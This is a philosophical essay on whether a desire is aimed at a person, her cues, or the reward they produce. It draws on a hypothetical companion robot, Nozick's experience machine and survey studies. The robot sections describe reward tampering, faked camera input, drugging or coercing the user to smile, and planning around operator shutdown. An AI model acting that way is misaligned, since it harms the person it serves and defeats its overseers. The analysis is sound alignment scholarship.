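# Caring about a person versus caring about the experience of their presence

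## Three things a wish for company can be aimed at

Caring about a person and caring about the experience of that person's presence are different motives that usually lead to the same behavior. A man who visits his sister every Sunday may want her life to go well, or he may want to see her and hear her voice, or he may want only the warm feeling he has on the drive home. Philosophers have separated such motives with thought experiments such as Robert Nozick's machine, which produces experiences without the events that normally cause them. Psychologists have studied what people and animals will accept in place of company. The distinction also arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers train some systems with rewards, because a program can detect a smile far more easily than it can detect whether anyone is happy.

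In an invented example, a household robot lives with a woman called Anna, and its makers hope it will be good company for her. Software checks each image from the robot's camera for a smile on Anna's face. If it finds one, it writes a 1 into a slot in the robot's memory called the reward register; otherwise it writes a 0. A training program then adjusts the robot to do more of whatever tends to bring 1s. The parts of this example are realistic. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a study of agents that learn from people's facial expressions, describes an earlier tutoring robot for children whose reward combined the child's engagement with how pleasant or unpleasant the child's expression looked.

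Suppose the robot becomes capable enough to find four ways to keep receiving 1s. It can keep Anna real company by cooking with her, learning which jokes she likes, and leaving her alone when she wants that. It can hold a tablet up to its own camera and play a recording of Anna smiling. It can pressure Anna into smiling, for example by withholding her medicine until she does, or drug her tea to make her grin. Or it can overwrite the register in its own memory with a permanent 1, after which neither the camera nor Anna affects it.

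A cue is a perceptible sign of a person or their feelings, such as a smile, a voice, a touch or a thumbs-up. The recording is a simulated companion because it produces the cues of a person with no such person behind them. The drugged or frightened Anna is a manipulated companion. She is real, but the robot has altered or pressured her so that she gives the cue that earns the reward.

### What the robot might want

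The robot's desire could be about Anna herself and how she fares. Anna would then be the desire's referent, the thing in the world that it is about. The desire could instead be for the cue, which is the smile in the camera image, or for the reward, which is the 1 in the register. For a creature with feelings, the counterpart of the 1 would be the pleasure that a friend's smile produces.

| Option | If the robot wants Anna to fare well | If it wants the cue | If it wants the reward |
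|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Anna company | Best, even on days without smiles | Good while she smiles often | Good while she smiles often |
| Play a recording | Useless: Anna gains nothing | Best: cheap, and never in a bad mood | Good while the camera works |
| Pressure or drug Anna | Harmful | Good if she cannot resist | Good if she cannot resist |
| Overwrite the register | Useless | Useless: no smile appears | Best: a permanent 1 |

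A robot that wants Anna to fare well will tolerate long runs of zeros. If her mother has just died, it doesn't need her to smile this week. For a robot with either of the other desires, the zeros are a problem, and they give it a reason to look for the tablet.

The drug example shows that caring about Anna takes more than wanting smiles from the living Anna. A robot with only that desire would reject the recording but still choose the drug. The desire must also concern how she fares. Making the cue richer doesn't help either. A robot that wants Anna's face, voice and touch together is harder to satisfy with a fake, but a good enough fake would still satisfy it. An agent may have more than one of these desires at once, as people presumably do.

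### Why ordinary behaviour does not tell the desires apart

On an ordinary day, Anna, the cue and the reward are linked in one causal chain. Anna enjoys the joke, so she smiles, so the detector fires, so the register reads 1. If the robot has no tablet, no drug and no access to its own memory, it can produce the smile or the 1 only through Anna's enjoyment, so all three desires lead it to tell the joke. An engineer could watch the robot for years without learning which desire it has, because all three hypotheses predict the same tea and jokes.

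The learner is in the same position as the engineer. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent that weighs rival models of where its reward comes from. In one model, the reward equals the number typed at a certain keyboard, or some simple function of a certain camera's pixels. In a more benign model, the reward depends on satisfying the operators. Both can fit all the evidence so far. A purely Bayesian agent, which updates its confidence in each model as evidence arrives, would gain from trying the trick once to see which model was right. For Anna's robot, that would mean holding up the tablet.

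Opportunity is therefore informative only up to a point. Suppose the engineer leaves a tablet on the kitchen counter and the robot ignores it. The robot may care about Anna, or it may have foreseen that the engineer would switch it off. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a capable AI planner that expects its programmers to intervene will treat the intervention as another obstacle to plan around. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who studies the motivations of reward-trained systems and the human social instincts that might serve as a model for them.

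### How a rewarded agent chooses

Predicting the robot's choice takes some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical reward that follows its actions. The reward function is the rule that computes this training signal at each moment. For Anna's robot it is a few lines of code: 1 if the detector finds a smile, 0 if it does not. In the textbook formulation the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, and the usual way to add it up is the discounted return:

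G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward and R₂ the one after it. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The robot goes for the smile it can get soonest when γ is near 0. As γ approaches 1, it becomes willing to cook for an hour to get an evening of smiles, and it could also be willing to work for a week to gain access to the register.

The agent cannot look up its future rewards, so it learns a value function, which estimates how much reward is likely to follow a given situation or plan. After each step, training moves the estimate a little towards what actually came next. An empty kitchen at six o'clock brings no reward in itself, but it acquires a high value if dinner and smiles usually follow.

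The agent may also learn a world model, a picture of what exists and what its own actions would cause. To plan, the agent uses its world model to predict the outcomes of possible plans, scores those outcomes with its value function, and carries out the plan with the best score.

Byrnes stresses that the value function scores plans while the agent is comparing them, and the reward function runs only after the agent has acted. When the robot first considers overwriting its register, its choice therefore depends on the score its value function gives the idea, rather than on the size of the reward that would follow. That value function was trained on months of tea and jokes and has never scored this idea before. Byrnes gives the example that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts. Their brains' reward function would rate the drug highly, but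 they refuse it because their value function rates it badly. It therefore makes sense to call the value function the robot's learned desires, without claiming that the robot feels anything.

Specification gaming means scoring well on the reward function as written, in a way its designer did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 cases. In one, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, an agent meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator. The recording, the drug and the overwritten register would all be specification gaming too.

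Goal misgeneralization means learning desires that fit the reward in training but differ from it in new situations. Anna's robot would need this to want her good, even though the name suggests a defect. The robot is rewarded for smiles, so if it came to want Anna's good, and left the tablet alone for that reason, it would have learned to want something other than what it was rewarded for.

Wireheading broadly means getting reward by acting on the reward signal or its inputs instead of on what the signal was meant to track, though authors draw the boundary in different places. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) treats it as a special case of specification gaming. The name recalls experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centre through an implanted electrode, and forgot to eat and sleep.

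*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent gets. It then describes two ways an agent can exploit the gap between them. The agent can tamper with the reward function by changing its code or output, as it does when it overwrites the register. The paper notes that some authors reserve the word "wireheading" for this. The agent can also leave the reward function intact and feed it false information. In the paper's toy example, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, and it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Anna on a tablet is false information of the same kind.

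Drugging Anna is harder to classify. The camera and software work, and her smile is real. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) calls an action task-focused if it affects what the agent observes only by changing the state of the world. It reserves "wireheading" for actions that are not task-focused and that exploit the channel between world and observation. Drugging Anna changes the picture by changing Anna, so it is not wireheading on this definition.

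Everitt and colleagues count an act as tampering with the input when it pushes the relation between the observation and the task-relevant features of the world outside its intended range. Whether the drug counts as tampering therefore depends on what the designer meant the camera to measure. If the camera was meant to measure Anna's happiness, the drug is tampering because it breaks the relation between her happiness and what the camera records. It isn't tampering if the camera was meant to measure the shape of her mouth, since the drug leaves that relation unchanged.

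### The symbol grounding problem for social instincts

The makers would struggle to write a rule that rewards the robot for Anna's happiness instead of her smiles, because they write the reward function before the robot has met her. They already know where the camera image will arrive, so they can attach a smile detector to it. But they don't know where in the world model the concept "Anna" will form. Months of experience will form it as a pattern of activity in a large network, alongside patterns for her moods, her sister and her opinion of the robot, and none of these patterns will have a label that the reward function could look up.

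Turner (2022) argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that evolution faced a similar obstacle, using a comparison with AI. Suppose a designer wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the designer probably cannot write a program that will inspect the finished network and reliably report how many trees the AI believes there are. Genes have much the same problem with the brain. They can specify a detector for cute faces and connect it to the retina, because the relevant nerve cells are in predictable places. But Turner argues that they cannot specify a circuit that fires when someone thinks about their family, because the location of that thought in the brain cannot be specified in advance.

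Byrnes names this problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025) and illustrates it with an everyday insult. An acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics that seems to imply she thinks her listener is stupid, and the remark stings. The listener learned everything that makes it an insult (who Rita is, what the politics are about, what she left unsaid) over a lifetime. Yet according to Byrnes, the circuitry that produces the sting is inborn, and it has to respond to that learned pattern and not to countless others. The problem is how a fixed reward rule can find, among an agent's learned and unlabelled concepts, the ones that stand for other people and their feelings.

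Byrnes argues that a learning algorithm can't work out the connection without a signal to correct it, and something has to compute that signal. The makers of Anna's robot could train a second network to recognise "Anna is happy" inside the first, but they would need examples labelled happy and unhappy. If the smile detector supplies the labels, the second network's training still depends on detecting smiles.

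Harnad had earlier used the phrase "symbol grounding" for a different problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, he asked how symbols can mean anything to the system that uses them if only other symbols explain them, and compared the task to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. In Byrnes's problem, the robot already has a working concept of Anna, which it can use to predict where she will be at six and what will amuse her. The problem is that this concept isn't connected to the robot's reward function.

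### Prediction and design

People who argue about an agent like this do not always say which of two questions they mean. The first is which of the four options the agent would choose, given its reward function. The answer depends on what its value function has come to score highly, which in turn depends on its training, how good its world model is, and which options it has had a chance to try.

The second question, about design, is what reward would make the robot choose the real person. Byrnes asks more generally what source code a programmer should write to make an AI care intrinsically about something. Answering the prediction question may not answer the design question. A robot trained on smiles might choose the tablet even though some other reward would have led it to choose Anna. And if a robot trained on smiles did come to care about her, its makers could not count on a second robot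 doing the same until they knew why the first one had.

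## The experience machine with other people in it

Watching Anna's robot on ordinary days does not show which desire it has. With people, asking is quicker than waiting for an unusual day. We can describe a situation in which an experience comes without its normal cause and ask what they would choose. The best-known example is Nozick's (1974) *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*.

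### Nozick's two versions

In the 1974 version, neuropsychologists stimulate the brain of someone floating in a tank, so that the person believes they are writing a great novel or making a friend. The person picks two years of experiences from a large library, lives through them without knowing about the tank, and then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. Nozick expects his readers to refuse, and he suggests three reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and a body in a tank is neither kind nor brave. They also want contact with something deeper than a world that other people have made up.

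Other people hardly figure in Nozick's thought experiment. Making a friend is one of the experiences the machine offers, and he mentions everyone else mainly to say that they can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay outside to look after them. He then imagines further machines to provide what the first one lacks. One of them, the "result machine", produces in the world whatever results its user would have produced.

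If the man who visits his sister every Sunday wanted only for her life to go well, he could set the result machine to look after her and enter the experience machine with a clear conscience. If that still strikes him as a loss, he wants to be there with her himself, besides wanting her welfare and his own experience.

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick returned to the machine and said more about other people. The experiences on offer now include loving someone and being loved in return. The choice is for the rest of one's life, friendly beings from another galaxy run the equipment, and users forget that they entered. One distressing thing about the machine, he now says, is that each user is alone in an illusion. So he imagines a machine that gives everyone the user cares about a matching part of the same illusion. He finds this less objectionable but still objects, because people want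 both "the actuality and the sharing".

Nozick does not say how the matching works, but it determines whether people in the tanks respond to each other. If the equipment carries signals from tank to tank, a friend's laugh is still her response to the joke, as it would be over the telephone. If the equipment scripts both parts, the laugh only happens at the same time as the joke, and she isn't really laughing at anything. Nozick seems to have the scripted kind in mind, since he thinks that a person on the machine would not make any choices.

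### From refusing the machine to what matters

The usual target of the thought experiment is hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out the case against it premise by premise. Together with a further step that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes, it runs roughly like this:

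1. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality to a life in the machine.
2. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of its mattering to so many people is that it is good in itself for a person to live in touch with reality.
4. So something besides experience contributes to well-being, and hedonism is false.

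Suppose for now that most people would refuse to plug in; this section discusses the survey evidence later. Their reasons might have nothing to do with caring about reality. They may doubt that the machine will work, find the tank frightening, or dislike any large change. They may also find the thought of plugging in unpleasant. Nozick tells his readers to disregard a few moments of distress, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people put off going to the dentist to avoid such moments.

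The encyclopedia also reports a bolder reply by Silverstein (2000), who argues that pleasure shapes all our desires as they form, so even the refusal of a pleasant life ultimately results from pleasure-seeking. According to the encyclopedia, the hedonist must then postulate an unconscious desire for pleasure behind a conscious choice of less of it. A simpler difficulty is that even if pleasure explained how the man came to have all his desires, including his wish for his sister to be well, that wish would still be about his sister.

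The step from what matters to people to what is good for them needs separate support. Most people value wealth, but it does not follow that someone indifferent to wealth is making a mistake. For this reason the encyclopedia treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, not as a deduction. Nozick did not want to base his case on how many people share the desire. He held that connection with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. But a reader who wants to know only what people's desires are about can stop at the second premise and does not need a theory of well-being.

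### Butler's stone

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, made a more general argument about pleasure and its objects in his *Sermons* of 1726. His opponents held that everyone ultimately desires only their own pleasure, a claim about motives that philosophers call psychological hedonism to distinguish it from the hedonist theory of well-being. Butler argued that eating food gives more pleasure than swallowing a stone because people have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure comes from satisfying that appetite, so the appetite must already have existed, and it was for food rather than for pleasure.

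In the same way, the man is delighted to hear that his sister got the job because he wanted things to go well for her. A stranger with no such wish would feel little at the same news. On Butler's view, the warm feeling can't be all the man wants, because it comes from his wish for her to do well.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, replied in "Hedonism and Butler's Stone" (1992). He objected that some pleasures satisfy no earlier desire: the smell of lilac through an open window can please someone who was not wanting to smell anything. His more damaging objection was that Butler's conclusion does not follow even for pleasures that do satisfy a desire. The hedonist believes in this sequence:

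desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

Butler's argument supports the claim that the pleasure of eating depends on a desire for food, but it leaves open whether that desire came from an earlier desire for pleasure. Hedonists accept that people want food, but claim that they want it as a means to pleasure. In the same way, the man might want good news of his sister for the good feeling it gives him. Butler can show that the man's desire is about his sister, but not that he wants the good news for its own sake.

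The experience machine is more or less the test this dispute needs. If the man wants his sister to do well only as a means to the glow, then an offer of the glow without her should make that wish pointless. If he still cares how she fares when the glow is certain either way, that counts against the hedonist, though not conclusively. Habits can outlast their purpose, as when some people go on saving money long after they have any use for it.

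Butler's premise is false for Anna's robot. The register reads 1 at the first smile whether or not the robot wanted a smile. The robot gets rewards on its first morning, before it has any desires for them to satisfy, and it acquires desires later, as training builds up the value function. So we can't infer that the robot wanted anything for Anna just because her smile rewards it.

### The deceived businessman and the made-to-measure friend

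The tank changes many things at once, including the user's body, freedom and safety. A case from Shelly Kagan (1994), retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, changes much less. A successful businessman is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues and community respect him. In a second version, he has all the same experiences, but the people around him only pretend to love and respect him, for their own gain. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for him, but most people feel that the first is better. Nozick had earlier asked a similar question: would parents want their child to have a contented life in which friends secretly mock the child's art and an apparently faithful partner has affairs?

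The businessman wants his wife to love him. In the second life, she is a real person who really does smile at him, but she doesn't feel the affection her smile is supposed to show. He therefore fails to get what he wants every day and never finds out. Wanting the company of real people doesn't capture his desire, just as wanting smiles from the living Anna would not stop the robot from drugging her tea.

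*Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) tested how laypeople judge a deceived man. As *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues) describes the set-up, the man feels cheerful and satisfied, but only because he does not know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated his life before and after they learned of the deception. For about two thirds of the participants in these studies, external conditions had no effect on whether they considered a person "happy". External conditions had more effect on ratings of "doing well", "good life" and "enviable life", but the person's state of mind counted for far more on every term.

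In a separate experiment in *The folk concept of the good life*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) had 283 Americans compare characters who were equally contented but morally very different, such as a slave owner and a doctor. Most participants rated the two as equally happy and as doing equally well, but only a small minority thought they led equally good lives. "Good life" evidently covers more than how well someone is faring, so ratings of "doing well" are better evidence than ratings of "good life" that deception harms the person deceived. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had raised a related worry about comparing lives that feel identical. They suggested that people prefer the real life for the moral reason that it contributes more to the world, not because it is better for the person living it.

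These participants all judged someone else's life, so their ratings don't measure what the deceived man himself wants. A participant could call him perfectly happy and also expect him to be horrified if he found out.

Company can go wrong even without deception. In his essay "Interpersonal Entanglement" (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, considered a different fantasy, in which everyone lives in comfort with artificial companions designed to please them and nobody needs to be fooled about what the companions are. He grants that this would be more fun than many better-known utopias. But he objects that it would disentangle people from one another, and he thinks dealing with minds that have their own purposes is one of the most complicated and valuable parts of human life.

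Daily Philosophy's *Simulating Pleasure* describes the appeal of simulated friends who always show up on time and a simulated family that always appreciates you. *Re-Examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions* discusses Replika, a commercial chatbot that imitates a relationship and adapts it to the user.

A friend's laugh is informative because she might not have laughed. A companion built to laugh at its owner's jokes will laugh at the bad ones too. That suits an owner who wanted to hear laughter, but not one who wanted to amuse a friend. Either the companion isn't conscious, so there is nobody to amuse, or it is conscious but its builders fixed its reaction before it heard the joke. Designing a companion to be punctual doesn't raise the same problem, since people do wish their friends were punctual.

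### What people choose when researchers ask

For decades philosophers mostly assumed that nearly everyone would refuse the machine. Weijers (2013) tested this in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* by surveying four classes of first-year marketing and philosophy students. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's own, 66 (about 84%) preferred reality.

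According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused gave written reasons that rejected some part of the set-up, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Another 9% wrote that coming out every two years would be depressing. Weijers suspected that status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, also distorted the responses. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* he illustrates this bias with students who were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar. Only about 10% took the chance to swap, though roughly half should have wanted the other gift.

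So Weijers wrote a scenario meant to remove these distortions. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and that nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must spend the rest of his life in one or the other. Weijers told the students to ignore the effects on Boris's family and friends and say what would be best for Boris. This time 54.5% chose the machine. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 points of the shift of about 40 percentage points to removing irrelevant features, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and another 12 to the stranger having already spent half his life in the machine.

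Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question. He asked undergraduates with no background in philosophy to imagine that they had lived their whole lives in a machine and could now leave it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose to leave when he gave no details about the life outside, 13% when he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and 50% when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. He concluded that people value the life they are used to, even if it is virtual. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that aversion to risk may also influence the choice, and points to users of online worlds such as Second Life who find meaning there.

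Each group had only about 24 students, so the 13% is three people. That figure comes from the prison version of the reversed machine, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as the result for the reversed machine in general. A wish to stay out of prison shows little about attachment to the status quo. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, takes the gap between the prison and Monaco results as a sign that people value both pleasure and reality, and give pleasure more weight.

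Basil Smith (2011) offered a different explanation of De Brigard's results, which is that leaving the machine means losing everyone in it. Weijers had described a version in which a philosopher wakes up in reality and finds his father there, but after a few conversations it is clear that this man is not the person he knows as "Dad". Someone who then goes back into the machine may still care whether people are real. He may be attached to the people he knew, or to what he took them to be, and not yet to anyone outside. Smith also tested a wider range of people than De Brigard, in two countries. In his version, where leaving meant starting life anew, 71% preferred to stay in the machine, compared with 59% in the closest of De Brigard's versions.

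In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) recruited American adults online to test the importance of relationships directly. He described a machine that serves only one person and supplies "enhanced versions" of that person's favourite people. Of 140 respondents, 42% said that accepting would be best for them. A second group of 101 read the same offer but was also told that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be permanently out of contact. In that group, 68% accepted.

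Weijers concludes that reality matters less to people than other people do, and that they don't want to lose the experience of continuing their relationships. His numbers fit the first claim well, but the second is harder to establish. Both versions offered enhanced companions inside the machine, and they differed in whether the real family outside was within reach or gone for good. A respondent who stayed out for her real sister's sake would lose that reason once the sister was out of reach, and might then accept the simulation as a consolation. But a respondent who cared about company only as an experience, and who also liked being in the real world, would answer the same way, because staying out had become lonely. A third version, with convincing stand-ins for the family outside the machine, would help separate these two motives.

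In the 2018 slides, respondents who called their relationships supportive and rewarding were, if anything, more willing than others to plug in, after Weijers accounted for their other answers. This is the opposite of what one might expect, but he warns that he looked through many variables without correcting for that, so the finding may well be chance.

Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the tank with a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% in their study would enter the machine and 53% would take the pill. The pill changes how a person feels without changing what the person perceives, so someone who takes it still goes home to the same family. That may be why more people accept it, though swallowing a pill is also much more ordinary than floating in a tank with electrodes in one's brain. The pill tests whether people want their feelings to fit their circumstances,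 not whether they would give up those circumstances.

Rowland removed the extra pleasure instead. He gave 81 people online a version of the Boris story in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them (90%) chose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland did not let participants call the lives equal. It also describes a "freebie problem", which is that anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism loses nothing by picking reality. Rowland's participants had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, which partly answers the first objection. The freebie problem remains, so his result shows how common the preference for reality is but not how much pleasure anyone would give up for it.

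In *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018), Löhr reports evidence that philosophers are not immune to the biases that affect laypeople. According to the encyclopedia's account, 46% of the philosophers in his study who chose reality had misread or resisted the scenario, compared with 39% of the laypeople who chose it.

The claim that the vast majority would refuse therefore holds for Nozick's original wording but not for the cleaner versions. The share who refuse drops to 58% among Americans choosing for themselves, and to a little under half among students choosing for Boris. Still, many people turn down a large gain in pleasure to stay in the real world, and nearly all choose reality when they lose nothing by it. This makes it likely that many people want something besides experience, but not that it usually outweighs pleasure.

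One of Weijers's students refused the machine because "I have responsibilities to others". Among Löhr's philosophers, one wrote that he or she could not ignore "my husband and son", and another that "Gf would be sad". Both surveys were about well-being, so these people had not followed the instructions, and the researchers had reason to discount their answers. But the answers are better evidence about caring for another person than most of the others. The last respondent counted his girlfriend's sadness even though he would never experience it, since he would be in a tank, experiencing a cheerful copy of her.

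### Wanting, faring well, and what a desire is about

Discussions of the machine tend to mix claims about what people want, what is good for them, and what their desires are about. The surveys mostly measure what people choose, or what they think someone should choose. A choice shows which desire was strongest, but not which weaker desires the person also had. For example, a student who stays in the machine to avoid prison may still want very much to meet her real family. What people want also differs from what is good for them, since they can want things that harm them and benefit from things they never thought to want.

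We can tell what a desire is about by asking what would fulfill it. The businessman's desire for his wife's love is unfulfilled in the second version of his life, however content he feels. This would be true even if nobody else shared the desire, if he would be better off without it, or if he would give up her love for enough money.

The makers of Anna's robot need to know whether a recording of Anna would give the robot what it wants. They don't need to settle whether a life with the tablet would be good for it, and they can't predict its behaviour from the percentage of students who would refuse to enter a tank. In the human cases, everyone inside the tank is content, even those who would have been most appalled at the idea of entering, because they no longer know where they are. Their contentment is therefore poor evidence of what they wanted before they entered. Similarly, a robot that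 settles in front of the tablet might want smiles on a screen, or it might want Anna and have mistaken the recording for her. To find out which, its makers have to see what it chooses when its world model correctly represents the tablet as a recording.

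## What makes a desire about one particular person

A desire can fail to be about Anna because it is only for the smile in the camera image. A robot with that desire would be satisfied by the tablet. A desire can also fail to be about her because it is for a type of person, such as a cheerful woman who likes bad jokes. A robot that wanted a cheerful woman would ignore the tablet, but it would be just as content if its makers moved it to a different woman who laughed as often.

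### Smiles and pixels

When Anna smiles, her mouth changes shape, light from her face reaches the camera, the sensor produces a pattern of pixels, and the detector fires. Each of these events helps cause the firing, so it isn't obvious why the firing should represent a smile rather than a pattern of pixels. Philosophers call this the distality problem, because the smile is the distal (far) cause and the pixels are a proximal (near) one. The same problem arises for eyes, since a cow in a field produces a cow-shaped image on the retina, yet we see the cow rather than the image.

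One family of theories, called teleosemantics, holds that what a state represents depends on what evolution selected the system behind it to do. In the usual example, certain cells in a toad's midbrain become active when something small and elongated moves lengthwise, as a worm does. The philosopher Karen Neander held that this activity represents such an object because the toad's visual system has the function of producing it in response to such objects. But the system can respond to worms only by responding to images on the retina, so evolution selected it for that as well.

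According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Neander holds that evolution selected the toad's response to the retinal image because it was a way of responding to the worm, not the reverse. The toad therefore represents the worm.

If the makers' purposes take the place of natural selection, Neander's rule implies that the detector in Anna's robot represents even her enjoyment. The makers wanted the software to respond to pixels as a means of responding to smiles, and to smiles as a means of responding to her enjoyment. Peter Schulte raised a similar difficulty, which Garson retells in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* In Schulte's example, an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads evolved to snap at red insects because they needed potassium. Neander's rule allows the toad's perception to represent potassium, although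 Neander wanted perception to represent only surface features such as color and shape.

### The answer from constancy

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, offered a different solution, based on perceptual constancy. A perceptual state shows constancy when it stays the same while the sensory input varies. A tennis ball seems to keep its size as it flies towards you, though its image on the retina grows. In Schulte's toad example, quoted in Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, an object one centimetre high produces an image 2 degrees high when far away and 32 degrees high when close. The same cells respond both times. Schulte concludes that the cells represent the object, because it is present on every occasion and no single retinal image is.

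Schulte requires the content to be the most natural cause, meaning the one that takes the fewest "or"s to describe. This excludes lists of retinal images such as "this image or that image or that other one", even though something on the list is present every time. Where several natural causes remain, as with the red insect, he picks the nearest, which is the redness.

Garson finds the rule against lists ad hoc and prefers an older answer from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a kangaroo rat can detect rattlesnakes by sight and sound, and can learn new signs of them, such as a smell. No fixed list of sensations gives the content of its snake-detecting state, because the list can always grow while the snake stays the same. Schulte replied in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022) that Dretske's answer has an empirical problem and a problem with response functions that change.

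Balthazar's deeper objection concerns how constancy works. He imagines a white surface beside a grey one that reflects half as much light. In good light they send 6 and 3 units of light to the eye, and when the lighting halves they send 3 and 1.5. A simple visual system could keep seeing the white surface as white by treating the brightest region as white. Its output would then be constant, as Schulte requires, but so would a feature of the incoming light, since the same region is the brightest in both cases. If the grey surface then gets three times as much light as the white one, they send 4.5 and 3 units, and the system sees the grey surface as white. Balthazar argues that real constancy mechanisms are more complicated but also rely on features of the stimulation that stay fixed. If so, constancy alone doesn't settle whether the state is about the surface or about the light.

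He also points out that constancy helps only if the system used it while evolving. If the makers had developed the smile detector only on pictures of Anna in one chair under one lamp, nearly the same pixels would have accompanied every smile. Nothing in that history would then favour the smile over the pixels as what it detects.

### The smile detector and the tracker

A reasonably good smile detector finds Anna's smile in daylight and lamplight, close up and across the room. Having some constancy of this kind is a reason to say that it represents the shape of her mouth rather than any particular set of pixels. But it does this using a pattern that all those images share, and a recording of Anna has that pattern too.

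Even if philosophers agreed on what the detector represents, the makers could use their answer only to determine when the detector is wrong. If its firing represents Anna's enjoyment, it is wrong when the robot holds up the tablet and when Anna smiles out of politeness, but the register reads 1 in both cases.

Now suppose the robot's world model also contains a tracker, a part that keeps an estimate of where Anna is and what she is doing. It can recognise her by her face, voice or footsteps, and it learns new signs, such as the cough she has this winter. When she leaves for the shops at nine, it still estimates where she is, although no camera or microphone is picking her up. If the robot plays the recording in the kitchen while Anna's footsteps cross the floor above, the smile detector fires, but a working tracker places her upstairs.

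This makes it much more plausible that the tracker's state is about Anna. Its signs of her come through different senses, new signs can be added, and for hours at a time it gets no sensory input from her that the state could be about instead. Balthazar's objection still applies in principle, since the tracker computes everything from past inputs, and some very complicated feature of those inputs may correspond to every estimate it makes. But the tracker also makes checkable predictions, such as that Anna will be back by ten with bread, and these are easily explained by there being a person at the shops.

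It is possible to track a person without caring about her. A burglar may keep careful track of a night watchman. A robot with an excellent tracker could use it to predict when Anna will smile, and have no other interest in her.

### This person or anyone like her

Someone who advertises for a tennis partner of about her own standard, free on Thursdays, would be happy with anyone who fits that description. A man who misses his sister wants to see her in particular, and another person who fit her description wouldn't do. Philosophers call the tennis player's desire *de dicto* (about what is said) and the brother's *de re* (about the thing itself).

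Robert Kraut's "Love De Re" (1986) compares loving a person to using a proper name, and Grau's "Love and History" (2010) defends the comparison. On an older theory, a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker has in mind. The philosopher Saul Kripke objected that people often refer successfully to someone even when their beliefs about that person are false. In Grau's example, someone's only belief about the singer Chubby Checker is that he wrote "The Twist". He didn't, but the speaker is still talking about Checker, not the person who wrote it. In Kripke's view, the name refers to Checker because its use traces back to him through a chain of causes.

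A thought can be about someone in the same way. The man's idea of his sister comes from decades of meeting her and hearing about her. He may be wrong about her job, her politics and what she thinks of him, and some stranger may match his idea of her better than she does. His worries are still about his sister, because she is the source of the idea. Grau cites a mocking example from David Cockburn, in which a father knows his son so badly that another boy better fits the father's description of him. If resemblance determined whom a thought is about, the father would have been worrying about the other boy.

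Many philosophers accept that two physically identical creatures can have thoughts about different things because their histories differ. If a second robot in another town had exactly the same memory contents as the first, but had formed them while living with a different woman exactly like Anna, the two robots would be thinking about different women. An engineer who examined only their memories could not tell which robot was thinking about which woman.

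History doesn't settle every case. Grau mentions Kripke's example of "Santa Claus", a name that probably once referred to a historical saint and now refers to a fictional character. If Anna moved out and a similar woman moved in without the robot noticing, its record of "Anna" would at first still be a record of Anna with some mistakes. After ten years, it might be fairer to call it a record of the other woman, though no theory gives the exact date of the change.

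### Not trading up

In the book that introduced the experience machine, Nozick remarked that love doesn't transfer to another person with the same characteristics, or even to one who "scores" higher on them. People may fall in love because of someone's wit, but they don't usually leave when they meet someone wittier. In *The Examined Life*, he connected this with the wish to form a "we". *Romantic Love* (Thomas Smith, 2011) explains that two people who form a "we" pool some of their decisions and their well-being. Trading up to another partner would destroy something one has come to regard as part of oneself.

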